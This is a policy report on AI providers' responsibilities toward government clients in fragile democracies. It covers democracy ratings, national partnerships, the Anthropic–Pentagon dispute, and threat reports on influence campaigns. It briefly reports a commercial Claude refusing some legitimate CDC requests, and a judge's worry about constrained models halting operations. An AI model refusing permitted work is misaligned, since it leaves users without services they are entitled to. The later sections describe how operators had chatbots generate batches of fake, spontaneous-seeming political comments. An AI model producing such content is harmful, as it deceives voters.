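# What AI providers owe when governments in fragile democracies are their customers

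## Fragile democracies and how their governments come to use AI

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell large AI models to governments as well as to businesses and private users. Civil servants use the models to draft and translate documents, write software, answer questions from the public and search records. A provider is a company that develops a model and sells or gives access to it. A government client is a public body that uses the model under a contract, a national partnership or a reseller's agreement. Each provider publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models, and a government can sometimes negotiate an exception.

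Governments differ from other customers because they can arrest people, stop their pensions and organise the elections that decide whether the governing party stays in office. In a country with independent courts, a free press and a legislature that questions the government, a provider is one safeguard among many against the abuse of those powers. A fragile democracy holds contested elections, but its courts, press, electoral bodies or legislature may fail to restrain those in power. A provider that sells to its government may be one of the few parties able to notice an abuse, and it is usually a foreign company that voters there did not choose.

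### Which countries count as fragile

Several organisations rate the world's democracies each year. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on the judgement of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use its scores to sort 179 countries and territories into four types:

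- Liberal democracies (31 at the end of 2025) hold free and fair elections, and their courts and legislatures also constrain the executive and protect civil liberties. Chile and Germany belong here.
- Electoral democracies (56) hold free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association, but fall short on those further constraints. Brazil, Kenya and Malta are examples.
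- Electoral autocracies (57) hold multiparty elections for the executive without enough of the freedoms that make an election fair. India, Rwanda and Singapore are in this group.
- Closed autocracies (35), such as China and the United Arab Emirates, hold no multiparty elections for the executive.

Fragile democracies are in the middle two groups, which together include 113 countries and range from Canada to Russia. Counting only the countries that are becoming less democratic gives a shorter list. Nord and colleagues count a country as autocratizing when small yearly falls on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1 within several years. At the end of 2025, 44 countries met that test, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 were becoming more democratic. The record was 50, in 2021. The drop since then is less reassuring than it looks, because a country also leaves the count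 once it has settled into autocracy, as Russia and Türkiye did.

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies, Georgia and Mexico among the latest. That share is high enough that a provider should plan for the possibility that a client will stop being a democracy during a three-year agreement, although it is not the probability of that happening, because episodes differ in length. The bodies that might step in are weakening too. Over the past decade, electoral commissions lost autonomy in 28 countries, and legislatures became less able to investigate the executive in 31.

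People dispute these ratings, even within V-Dem. Its steering committee released the same scores with a less alarming interpretation, that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both accounts can be right, because Nord and colleagues prefer averages weighted by population, in which India and the United States count for far more than Fiji, while the committee compared countries one by one. The committee has also not endorsed the four-way typology, which belongs to the researchers who devised it.

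The boundary between democracy and autocracy causes more practical trouble. Nord and colleagues estimate that there are 87 democracies, with a range of 74 to 95 to allow for error in the scores, and they place 21 countries near the line in a "grey zone". According to the advocacy group Democracy Without Borders, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia dropped to electoral autocracy in the latest edition, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria rose to electoral democracy. All six are in the grey zone, and V-Dem's researchers count Zambia among 18 democratizing countries despite its downgrade. A provider with a flat rule against selling to autocracies would have had to stop selling to the first three governments and could have started selling to the other three, based on distinctions that the raters themselves call uncertain.

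Ratings also go out of date. The current scores describe the situation on 31 December 2025, and V-Dem's experts reassess the conduct of elections only in election years. A country's score for how it runs elections can therefore be years old when a vote approaches, which is when that score matters most.

The same organisations rate the countries where providers have their headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and V-Dem's steering committee reported that the US score on its liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (plausible range 0.51 to 0.62), about three times the next-largest drop in the world. Nord and colleagues moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy and list it, along with the United Kingdom, among the 44 autocratizing countries. Freedom House (2026), a Washington organisation that scores countries on a 100-point scale,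 has lowered the US score by 12 points since 2005 but still rates the country Free, with a score of 81. L'Orient Today reported that Freedom House has historically received US government money, which President Trump has sharply reduced, so a sceptic could question its ratings because of either the funding or the cuts. By either organisation's figures, though, American providers face democratic fragility at home as well as abroad. This matters all the more because the US government has a say in which foreign governments get American models.

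### The ruling party and the state

The incumbent is the party or leader in office. The state is the set of permanent institutions that an incumbent runs for a time and then hands on. A provider that signs a contract with a country's government may be dealing with either, and in a fragile democracy the people in office often benefit from blurring the distinction.

Suppose four bodies in one country want to use the same AI model. The health ministry wants it to summarise patient records and plan vaccinations. The interior ministry, which in many countries runs the police, wants it to summarise files on people. The electoral commission, which organises the vote and announces the result, wants it to tell voters where and how to cast a ballot, and must stay independent of all the candidates. The ruling party's campaign wants speeches and messages. It is as entitled to that help as the opposition's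 campaign, but not entitled to have the public pay for it. The software may be identical in all four cases, and the two ministries may even type similar requests, but a mistake or an abuse would do very different damage in each.

For this reason a country's rating is a poor guide to any single request. A health ministry in an electoral autocracy can be a safer client than an interior ministry in an electoral democracy. But the separation between the four bodies weakens when a democracy declines. Nord and colleagues describe how the Trump administration dismissed independent inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, at 17 or more of them, and removed senior officials not personally loyal to the president from the justice and defence departments. A provider that had signed with one of those agencies a year earlier would have found its client under different oversight or leadership.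 Data and staff can also move between the bodies. Police may want a clinic's records, and an official with a ministry login may also work for the party.

Any public service that works well helps the incumbent at the next election, and voters are entitled to reward a government for good clinics. A provider should worry when its help benefits the ruling party but not the public.

### Four ways a government gets a model

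The most visible way for a government to get AI is through a direct contract. In September 2026 the US General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, agreed terms with OpenAI for federal, state, local and tribal bodies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), these bodies pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user a month. Under such a contract the provider knows which body it is serving and roughly how much that body uses the model. It can write limits into the agreement, shape how the model behaves and, if the terms allow, suspend the service.

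The more sensitive the work, the less a provider is likely to see of what officials type. In its July 2026 principles for national security and law enforcement partnerships, OpenAI accepted that its view of highly sensitive settings may be limited, and appropriately so. In those settings it relies on government oversight officials with the authority and access to check how an agency uses the technology, supplemented by audit logs and automated misuse detection where the risk warrants them. The arrangement therefore depends on how well those officials do their job. OpenAI also wrote that it should not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". Taken literally, that would rule out the security agencies of many fragile democracies.

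A national partnership is broader and looser. The provider agrees with a government, or with one ministry on its behalf, to supply tools, training or data centres across several fields. The two sides usually sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a statement of intent that often binds neither of them. The provider knows who it is dealing with and keeps control of the model, but it may not know when it signs which agencies will use the model.

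A government can also buy access to a model through a cloud company or a contractor. Cloud companies offer providers' models alongside storage and computing power, so a ministry that already rents servers can add a model without dealing with the provider. The cloud company then holds the account, the billing and often the logs. The provider can pass on its usage policy through the cloud company's terms, but it depends on the cloud company to notice breaches and act on them. A contractor might run a provider's model inside a product it builds to handle benefit claims or monitor social media. The contractor is then the provider's customer, and the ministry may not appear in the provider's records unless the provider has required the contractor to disclose it.

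The last route needs no agreement with the state. Officials open ordinary accounts, or the government hires a public relations or technology firm whose employees open them. Most of the political misuse that providers describe in their published threat reports came this way. The provider holds the conversations, so it can often see requests more clearly than under a security contract, but it knows little about who is making them beyond details like an email address, a payment method and a rough location. Providers therefore tend to know either who their client is or what the client requests, but seldom both. A provider can close an account quickly, but the user can open another.

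The routes can overlap. In May OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement with Malta's government to offer ChatGPT Plus, its paid consumer service, to all Maltese citizens alongside a course in AI literacy. This national partnership supplies ordinary consumer accounts to citizens, including officials and party workers. A government can also bypass all of these routes by downloading a model with openly published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and running it on its own machines. The developer then can't see how the government uses the model or withdraw access to it.

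### OpenAI for Countries

The best-documented national partnership programme is OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI launched in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It grew out of Stargate, OpenAI's project with Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI offered to help partner countries build domestic data centres, to provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT with a focus on health care, education and public services, and to raise a national start-up fund from local money and its own. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, and therefore in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". The company aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

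OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it took to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control. It also promised to coordinate with the US government, which controls the export of advanced technology. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that the company would work closely with Washington to determine where its technology could go. The US government has also acted as a sponsor. When Chile joined the programme in November 2026, a Commerce Department scheme that promotes American AI abroad backed the agreement. OpenAI is an "anchor partner" in that scheme.

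In a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access to its models, systems or intellectual property without its direct approval, and that it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it in a partner country. These controls cover who can access the models and where OpenAI deploys them, but OpenAI would not learn from them that a ministry had begun using an approved chatbot to identify its critics.

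OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that a localised ChatGPT may change in language or tone but not in the substance or balance of the facts it presents. If local law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must show the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also prohibits the use of its models, in any deployment, for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. But the promises about balance and visible omissions cover only services that OpenAI itself offers to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so they don't apply to a chatbot that a ministry builds on OpenAI's models. The company will also comply with legal requirements to omit content, and in an electoral autocracy the incumbent may have written those requirements. Telling users about an omission is much better than hiding it, but they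 still don't get the missing information.

The programme has since moved well beyond data centres. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026), a former British finance minister who now runs the programme, announced an expansion into education, health, skills training, disaster response, cybersecurity and support for start-ups. The terms have also loosened. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a non-binding pact with Chile's science ministry that sets no investment or purchasing commitment and leaves what each side will provide for later. Chile is a liberal democracy in V-Dem's scheme, so the vagueness may do little harm there. Elsewhere, it means the public learns of a deal before anyone has fixed the terms that would protect them.

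### Current deals with governments below full democracy

Rwanda, an electoral autocracy, signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic agreed to support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work against malaria and maternal deaths. The agreement also covers an earlier education partnership, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators and AI training for public servants. Software developers "across government institutions" get access to Anthropic's Claude models and its coding tool, Claude Code, along with training and usage credits. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the same three fields of health, education and government software development.

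A deal with such a government is easiest to defend when it covers health and schools. The developers' access deserves closer attention, because neither party's announcement names the institutions, and a coding tool is as useful to a police force as to a hospital. Anthropic wrote of "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced", and the ministry wrote of "strong country ownership". Both are reasonable answers to the complaint that foreign companies impose their products on African states. But they also leave the choice of uses largely to whoever holds office, and neither announcement set out limits specific to the agreement.

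In Singapore, also an electoral autocracy on V-Dem's scale, the money flows in the opposite direction from the 2025 template. Under an MOU that OpenAI (2026) announced in May, the company is committing more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI sector. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information described an applied AI laboratory as the centre of the partnership, which also aims to bring AI to citizens, businesses and the public sector. An investment of that size gives OpenAI influence in Singapore, but also something to lose if it ever has to object to what its partner is doing.

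Education has brought in the widest range of governments. In January OpenAI (2026) named the first eight members of a scheme that supplies ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, along with teacher training and joint research on learning. Of the eight, V-Dem classifies Kazakhstan as an electoral autocracy, and Jordan and the United Arab Emirates as closed autocracies. Greece, Italy and Slovakia are democracies on the list of 44 autocratizing countries, though the Italian partner is a conference of university rectors rather than the government. Only Estonia and Trinidad and Tobago are neither autocracies nor autocratizing.

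The United Arab Emirates does not meet any definition of a fragile democracy, yet it was the first partner in OpenAI for Countries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the agreement includes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts expected in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. The partners include G42, Oracle and Nvidia, and OpenAI developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four more deals with OpenAI, which Constantin said covered permits and investments. OpenAI had launched the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI, but its choice of first partner suggests that democratic standing was not the deciding criterion.

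## What a provider is responsible for, and who should decide

Most discussions of what companies owe the people affected by their business start from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The Principles add nothing to international law, and no court enforces them directly, but many governments and companies have adopted them as policy. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuse, companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies keep their responsibility even when the state neglects its duty, and obeying national law is not enough to meet it. This matters in a fragile democracy, where the state that is the provider's client may also be the source of the harm.

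### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under Principle 13, a company can cause a harm through its own activities, contribute to a harm that someone else causes, or be directly linked to a harm through its products or business relationships without having contributed to it. The Carter Center, which observes elections, lists this principle in its database of election standards. John Ruggie (2016), who drafted the Principles, explained in a letter to the head of the International Labour Organization that each kind of involvement brings a different responsibility, and that responsibility extends up and down a company's value chain. A ministry that buys a model through a reseller is therefore still the provider's concern.

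Suppose a police unit in a fragile democracy uses a provider's model to profile journalists. Officers feed in articles, phone records and social media posts, and the model returns a file on each reporter, with likely sources, relatives, debts and habits. The police then arrest some of the reporters and threaten others. What the provider owes depends on its own part in this:

| Involvement | What the provider did | What it must do |
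|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own staff gathered the journalists' personal data and compiled the files as a service | Stop, prevent a repeat and remedy the harm |
| Contributing | It adapted the model for the unit, relaxed its usage policy or trained the officers, when it knew or should have known the purpose | Stop contributing, press the police to end the rest of the harm and help to remedy it |
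| Directly linked | It sold ordinary access after reasonable checks, and the unit broke the usage policy | Press the police to end the harm; it may help with a remedy but does not have to |

Even in the first row the provider causes only the invasion of privacy. The police cause the arrests, and the provider contributes to them.

Few providers will go that far, so the hard cases fall between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. The difference matters because only a company that caused or contributed to a harm owes the victims a remedy. The UN human rights office's guide, *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights*, gives an example of each. A company that gives a government data about internet users contributes to the harm if the government uses the data to prosecute dissidents. When clinics use medical scans to identify female foetuses so that parents can abort them,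 the scanner's manufacturer is only linked to the harm. A general-purpose AI model resembles the scanner, because most of its uses are innocent. But the manufacturer has little to do with the scanner after shipping it, whereas a provider that runs a model on its own servers produces every file the police request. Once the provider has reason to know what the files are for, it is hard to argue that it is only linked to the harm.

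A provider can also become more responsible without doing anything new. In 2017 the UN human rights office, answering a question about banks, advised that a company that learns of a linked harm and takes no reasonable steps over time may end up contributing to it. In the police example, a journalists' union might send the provider evidence of the files. If the provider keeps serving the unit as before, it will find it harder every month to argue that it is only linked to the harm.

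Complicity is the usual word for a company's share of responsibility for harm that a client does with its help. In ordinary speech it can include profiting from an abuse, but the legal meaning is narrower. According to the commentary on the Principles, the usual test in international criminal law is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime. Because that test depends on knowledge, a provider might be tempted not to look. The Principles remove much of that incentive by expecting due diligence, the continuing work of finding, preventing and accounting for harm. A provider that never asked what the police unit did has a weaker excuse than one the police deceived.

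The UN human rights office applies the Principles to technology companies through its B-Tech Project, which treats what customers do with a product as part of the company's responsibility. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, approved its more recent *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in January. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that use it, so the provider, the cloud company and the contractor in a government deal each have their own due diligence to do. Petterson explains in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it is meant to help companies apply the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises, which use the same three kinds of involvement. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the campaign group OECD Watch describes the document as useful but regrets that it does not identify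 the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The guidance therefore gives a provider a procedure, but the provider has to work out for itself what to look for, such as a list of journalists.

### How severe the harm is

No provider can look into everything at once, so the Principles rank harms by severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is for each person (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how far anyone can undo it. One of these can be enough to make a harm severe.

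The police files might cover only forty reporters, so their scope is small, but their scale is large because a reporter may go to prison. Some of the damage is also permanent. A court can free the reporter and order the police to delete the file, but nobody can make a source anonymous again. A benefits chatbot that gives 200,000 people the wrong deadline has far greater scope, but the ministry can reopen applications and pay what it owes, provided that nobody has gone hungry or lost a home in the meantime. Under the Principles, a company that can't tackle every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make permanent. The provider should therefore deal with the police files first, even though the chatbot would draw more complaints.

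In elections, too, the same error becomes more severe as election day approaches. A commission can correct false information about polling places a month before the vote, but by the evening of polling day anyone misled has lost the chance to vote.

### Elected governments or the company

The police example is easy because almost nobody would defend it. The Principles help less when the use is contested, such as when police want to use a model to search seized phones or monitor a protest movement that has a violent fringe. Someone has to set the limit, and people disagree about who.

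The case for leaving these decisions to elected governments starts with accountability. Voters can dismiss a government but not a provider's executives, who answer to investors and usually settle their rules in private. A government also has to live with the consequences of going without a tool, including unsolved crimes. Its laws apply to every supplier, whereas each company would set its own limits and could change them without asking anyone. In a poorer country the provider is also foreign, and people there have good reason to resent a San Francisco company that overrules their parliament. People who like one company's veto might also object to the same power in the hands of a company whose values they dislike. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) accepts part of this argument, saying that companies should help inform the most consequential national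 security decisions but not make them alone. OpenAI accordingly supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Supporters of the company's right to decide reply that refusing to sell is different from governing. A government has no general right to a particular firm's labour, and a ministry refused by one provider can try another or build its own system. The provider also knows things about its model that a legislature does not, such as which tasks it performs unreliably. Surveillance laws often predate AI and assume that watching people takes a lot of staff, a requirement that once protected people even where the law did not. Most importantly, the law is weakest where an incumbent controls it, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left there.

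### Anthropic and the US Department of War

These two positions came into conflict in the United States in early 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed.

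Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was already looser than its public one. It allowed the Department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

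Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the Department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Those threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one of which Congress had passed out of concern that adversaries might sabotage military systems.

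The Department's best argument concerned control during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander having to telephone a software company in the middle of an operation shows why people want elected governments to decide. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic also could not have enforced a veto, because the limits existed only in the contract and it could not see the Department's requests or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. This weakens Hegseth's complaint, but it also shows how little the limits protected anyone, since Anthropic might never have known if the Department had broken them.

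OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break. It says the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble the limits the Department had just refused to accept from Anthropic, though the wording may differ in ways that matter. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If the terms really are similar, the quarrel was more about Anthropic insisting on its limits in public than about the uses themselves. Lin's ruling of 27 August supports that reading. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the sabotage law, and she granted an injunction against the federal ban and the contractor boycott.

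A different court, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. According to Lin's evidence, Anthropic could not have shut Claude down, so the more plausible danger is a model that refuses a request because of its training. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control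 and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a customer can find many such refusals by testing the model before relying on it, and the Department does test each new model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive before. For now, the two rulings let the Department keep Claude out of its own systems, while the wider bans remain unenforceable. The Department was already about to finish moving its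 classified work to other models in September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

Neither court ruled on whether the government or the company should set the limits on surveillance. Lin accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, and considered how far it could punish the one that had refused. The appeals court favoured the government more, accepting the refusal as part of what made Anthropic a risk. If that reasoning stands, other governments could cite it. A provider that refuses a ministry in a fragile democracy may face similar penalties, without an independent judge to review them.

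### When the incumbent writes the law

"All lawful uses" limits a client only if someone else decides what is lawful. In the United States, the Department faces a legislature it does not control and judges like Lin, although the administration has weakened some of the checks inside its own agencies, as the previous section described. In many fragile democracies, the governing party can pass a cybercrime law in a week that makes it an offence to insult the president. The police unit's files on journalists then become lawful evidence, and the provider's promise to support all lawful uses covers this use too.

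The argument for deferring to elected governments still holds in part. Every government writes laws that suit it, and a foreign company that ignored each law it found self-serving would be taking over the country's politics. Even a government with a weak parliament has more right than a provider to decide how to run its pensions, what to teach in schools or which crimes the police should pursue first. But that right depends on voters being able to remove the government, and on courts and other bodies being able to hold it to the law. A government that uses a model to track reporters, intimidate judges or mislead voters is attacking those conditions. It can't then cite its election as the reason a provider should help, because it is making the next election less meaningful.

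This gives a provider a narrower and more defensible ground for refusal than its own view of good policy. Before accepting a use because it is lawful, the provider can check whether a body outside the incumbent's control could learn of the use and stop it. A court that hears the police in secret and has never refused them does not meet that standard. The Principles support the same approach. When national law conflicts with international human rights, a company should obey the law where it operates but look for ways to honour those rights as far as it can. A provider can do both by declining to sell to the police, unless the law forces it to sell.

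The company's record as a guardian is no reason for complacency, however. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it still refused. A provider with less money might have given way. Both of its objections were also narrower than they first appeared. The weapons objection rested on reliability and would weaken as models improve. Companies tend to understand the risks in their own country best, and the surveillance objection protected Americans. The same contract let the Department use Claude for foreign intelligence, so a journalist in Nairobi had no equivalent protection from the US government.

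### Outside bodies

Some people would give the decision to a third party, because governments and providers both have an interest in the outcome. A court, an independent regulator or an international body can hear both sides, publish its reasons and apply the same rule to every provider.

The existing bodies fall well short of this. Countries that adopt the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises must each set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies. The journalists' union could complain to the one in the provider's home country. These offices can mediate and publish findings, but a case may take longer than the journalists' prison sentences, and the offices can't compel a company to do anything. Domestic courts can, but the incumbent may have appointed the judges. Even in the United States, with well-funded lawyers on both sides, the two courts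 took more than five months to rule and then disagreed. An outside body also needs evidence, and when the customer is a security agency, the evidence may be in logs that neither the provider nor the public can read.

Outside bodies are therefore poorly placed to approve each use in advance. They are more useful for setting minimum requirements that neither the provider nor the government may bargain away, and for reviewing disputes afterwards. International human rights standards already provide much of that minimum, and a provider can defend a refusal more easily by citing them than by appealing to its own morals. Above the minimum, if the country has institutions able to check the elected government, that government should decide. Where those institutions are missing or captured, the provider has to set stricter limits of its own and should publish them so that people in the country can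 dispute them.

### Refusing whole countries

A provider that sold only to healthy democracies would avoid these difficulties, but it would also deny its services to people who live elsewhere. A rule against autocracies, electoral and closed, would exclude 92 of the 179 countries that V-Dem rates. Rwanda would lose Anthropic's help with its plan to eliminate cervical cancer. The women who need screening are not responsible for their country's weak institutions, and many have fewer alternatives than patients in Norway. Their government could still download an open model or buy from a less scrupulous company, and the interior ministry might well have the money to do so before the health ministry. A rule against countries where democracy is declining would be stranger still, because it would exclude the United States and the United Kingdom.

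This is a good argument for serving the people of a country, but providers can apply it too broadly. It supports a cancer programme or a school tool, but not a contract with a police unit that nobody can check. It is also much weaker for rich clients such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which can pay for alternatives. Since a provider earns money by accepting this argument, outsiders should ask for evidence that the benefits reach citizens, such as the number of clinics using the model and what happened to their patients.

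If fairness gives people in Kenya the same claim as Americans to useful AI, it also gives them the same claim to safeguards against its misuse. A provider that refuses to let the US government use a model for mass surveillance of Americans can hardly offer Kenya's government the same model without an equivalent limit to protect Kenyans.

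## What published threat reports show

Much of the public evidence about how people use AI models on behalf of those in power comes from the providers. OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024 and Anthropic since 2025. Each company describes misuse it found on its own service, including who seemed to be responsible, what they asked the model to do and which accounts it closed. Many of the cases are scams or hacking. Those that matter most for a fragile democracy are the surveillance of a government's critics and influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

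### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate most influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed it because investigators can seldom measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. They rarely know what its operators wanted, and many other things affect public opinion at the same time. But a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and investigators can observe how far it travels. The six categories are:

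1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or it appears on several platforms but does not spread beyond the communities where the operators planted it.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media report or reproduce it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

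An operation's rating can change over time. Nimmo put the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, at the top of the scale in late 2016 and near the bottom three years later. The scale also measures potential rather than actual impact. If a politician repeats an operation's false story in a debate, the operation reaches category 5 even if nobody believes the story.

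### Campaigns for those in office

Before Rwanda's election in July 2024, a network of accounts on X campaigned for President Paul Kagame, who was certain to win, having received more than 98% of the vote in 2017. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University report, exposed the network a month before the vote. In an article on allAfrica, a researcher from the same group counted at least 464 accounts and more than 650,000 messages since January. The accounts had also flooded online discussion of Rwanda Classified, a journalistic investigation critical of the government. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that the team discovered the use of AI through a leak of messages that someone had asked ChatGPT to write.

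OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), which followed up the Clemson lead, reports that users in Rwanda had asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda about how the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front had benefited the country. Accounts on X posted the comments with hashtags such as #ToraKagame24, some at hundreds of tweets an hour. OpenAI banned the users' accounts, then new ones that began generating similar content. The network had posted at least thousands of tweets, but OpenAI found none that had received more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

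Those numbers probably understate how many people saw the campaign. Its hashtags were at times among the ten most popular on X in Rwanda, so people who followed none of the accounts would have seen them, although other users were also posting the same hashtags. OpenAI did not give the operation a Breakout rating. It linked the activity to individuals in Rwanda but did not identify who, if anyone, employed them.

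In Ghana's competitive presidential election of December 2024, Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia ran against a former president, John Mahama. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) traces a covert campaign for Bawumia to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. The campaign centred on a website called Empowering Ghana, which was presented as a youth initiative's site but listed a street address in Australia. ChatGPT wrote articles for the site, posts for its social media pages and replies to those posts. The replies were often written in sets of 30, all posted by a single account.

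The campaign's Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but roughly half a million of them also followed one particular account about Australian legislation, which suggests that most were fake. Empowering Ghana had about 1,500 followers on X and about the same number on YouTube. OpenAI estimated that most of the Instagram posts had received no more than two genuine comments, and it put the operation in category 2. It closed the ChatGPT accounts before the election, but the campaign's last posts appeared on 8 December, the day after the vote, which Bawumia lost.

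Before the election, Dimitriadis reported in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information online, had found 171 fake accounts on X using ChatGPT to promote the ruling New Patriotic Party and attack its rival. OpenAI's account of the DigitSol case does not mention these accounts, so they may have belonged to a separate operation.

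OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects a campaign promoting Philippine President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in Makati, near Manila. The company's users gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, asked it to suggest themes for replies, and then had it write large numbers of comments on each theme. The comments, usually up to ten words long and written in English or Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English, praised Marcos or mocked Vice-President Sara Duterte, his former running mate. ChatGPT also drafted the company's sales pitches, which advertised five TikTok channels devoted to the president's agenda.

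The channels started in February 2025, three months before midterm elections, and gained between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each. Some of their videos had more than a million views and others fewer than 100. Dozens of otherwise empty accounts commented on them. On Facebook, the operators wanted to swamp the comment sections of news outlets, but the several hundred comments they generated for one post were among about 23,000 others. OpenAI again chose category 2, and it believed that the users tried several times to return after it banned them. It referred to a "presumed" client without naming one. Comm&Sense had not answered the Inquirer's request for comment when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*.

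Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts closed between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a person in Kenya who used Claude to write tweets in batches of 50 and told the model to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement but thought the operation was "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition, and rated it category 1.

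Campaigns like this one existed in Kenya before anyone used Claude for them. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a network of X accounts that attacked people protesting against a finance bill and defended President William Ruto. The network posted pictures, probably made with AI, of protesters carrying Russian flags, and a marketing firm that employs influencers appeared to be involved. Kenyan agencies already had customers and hired influencers before AI made this business cheaper.

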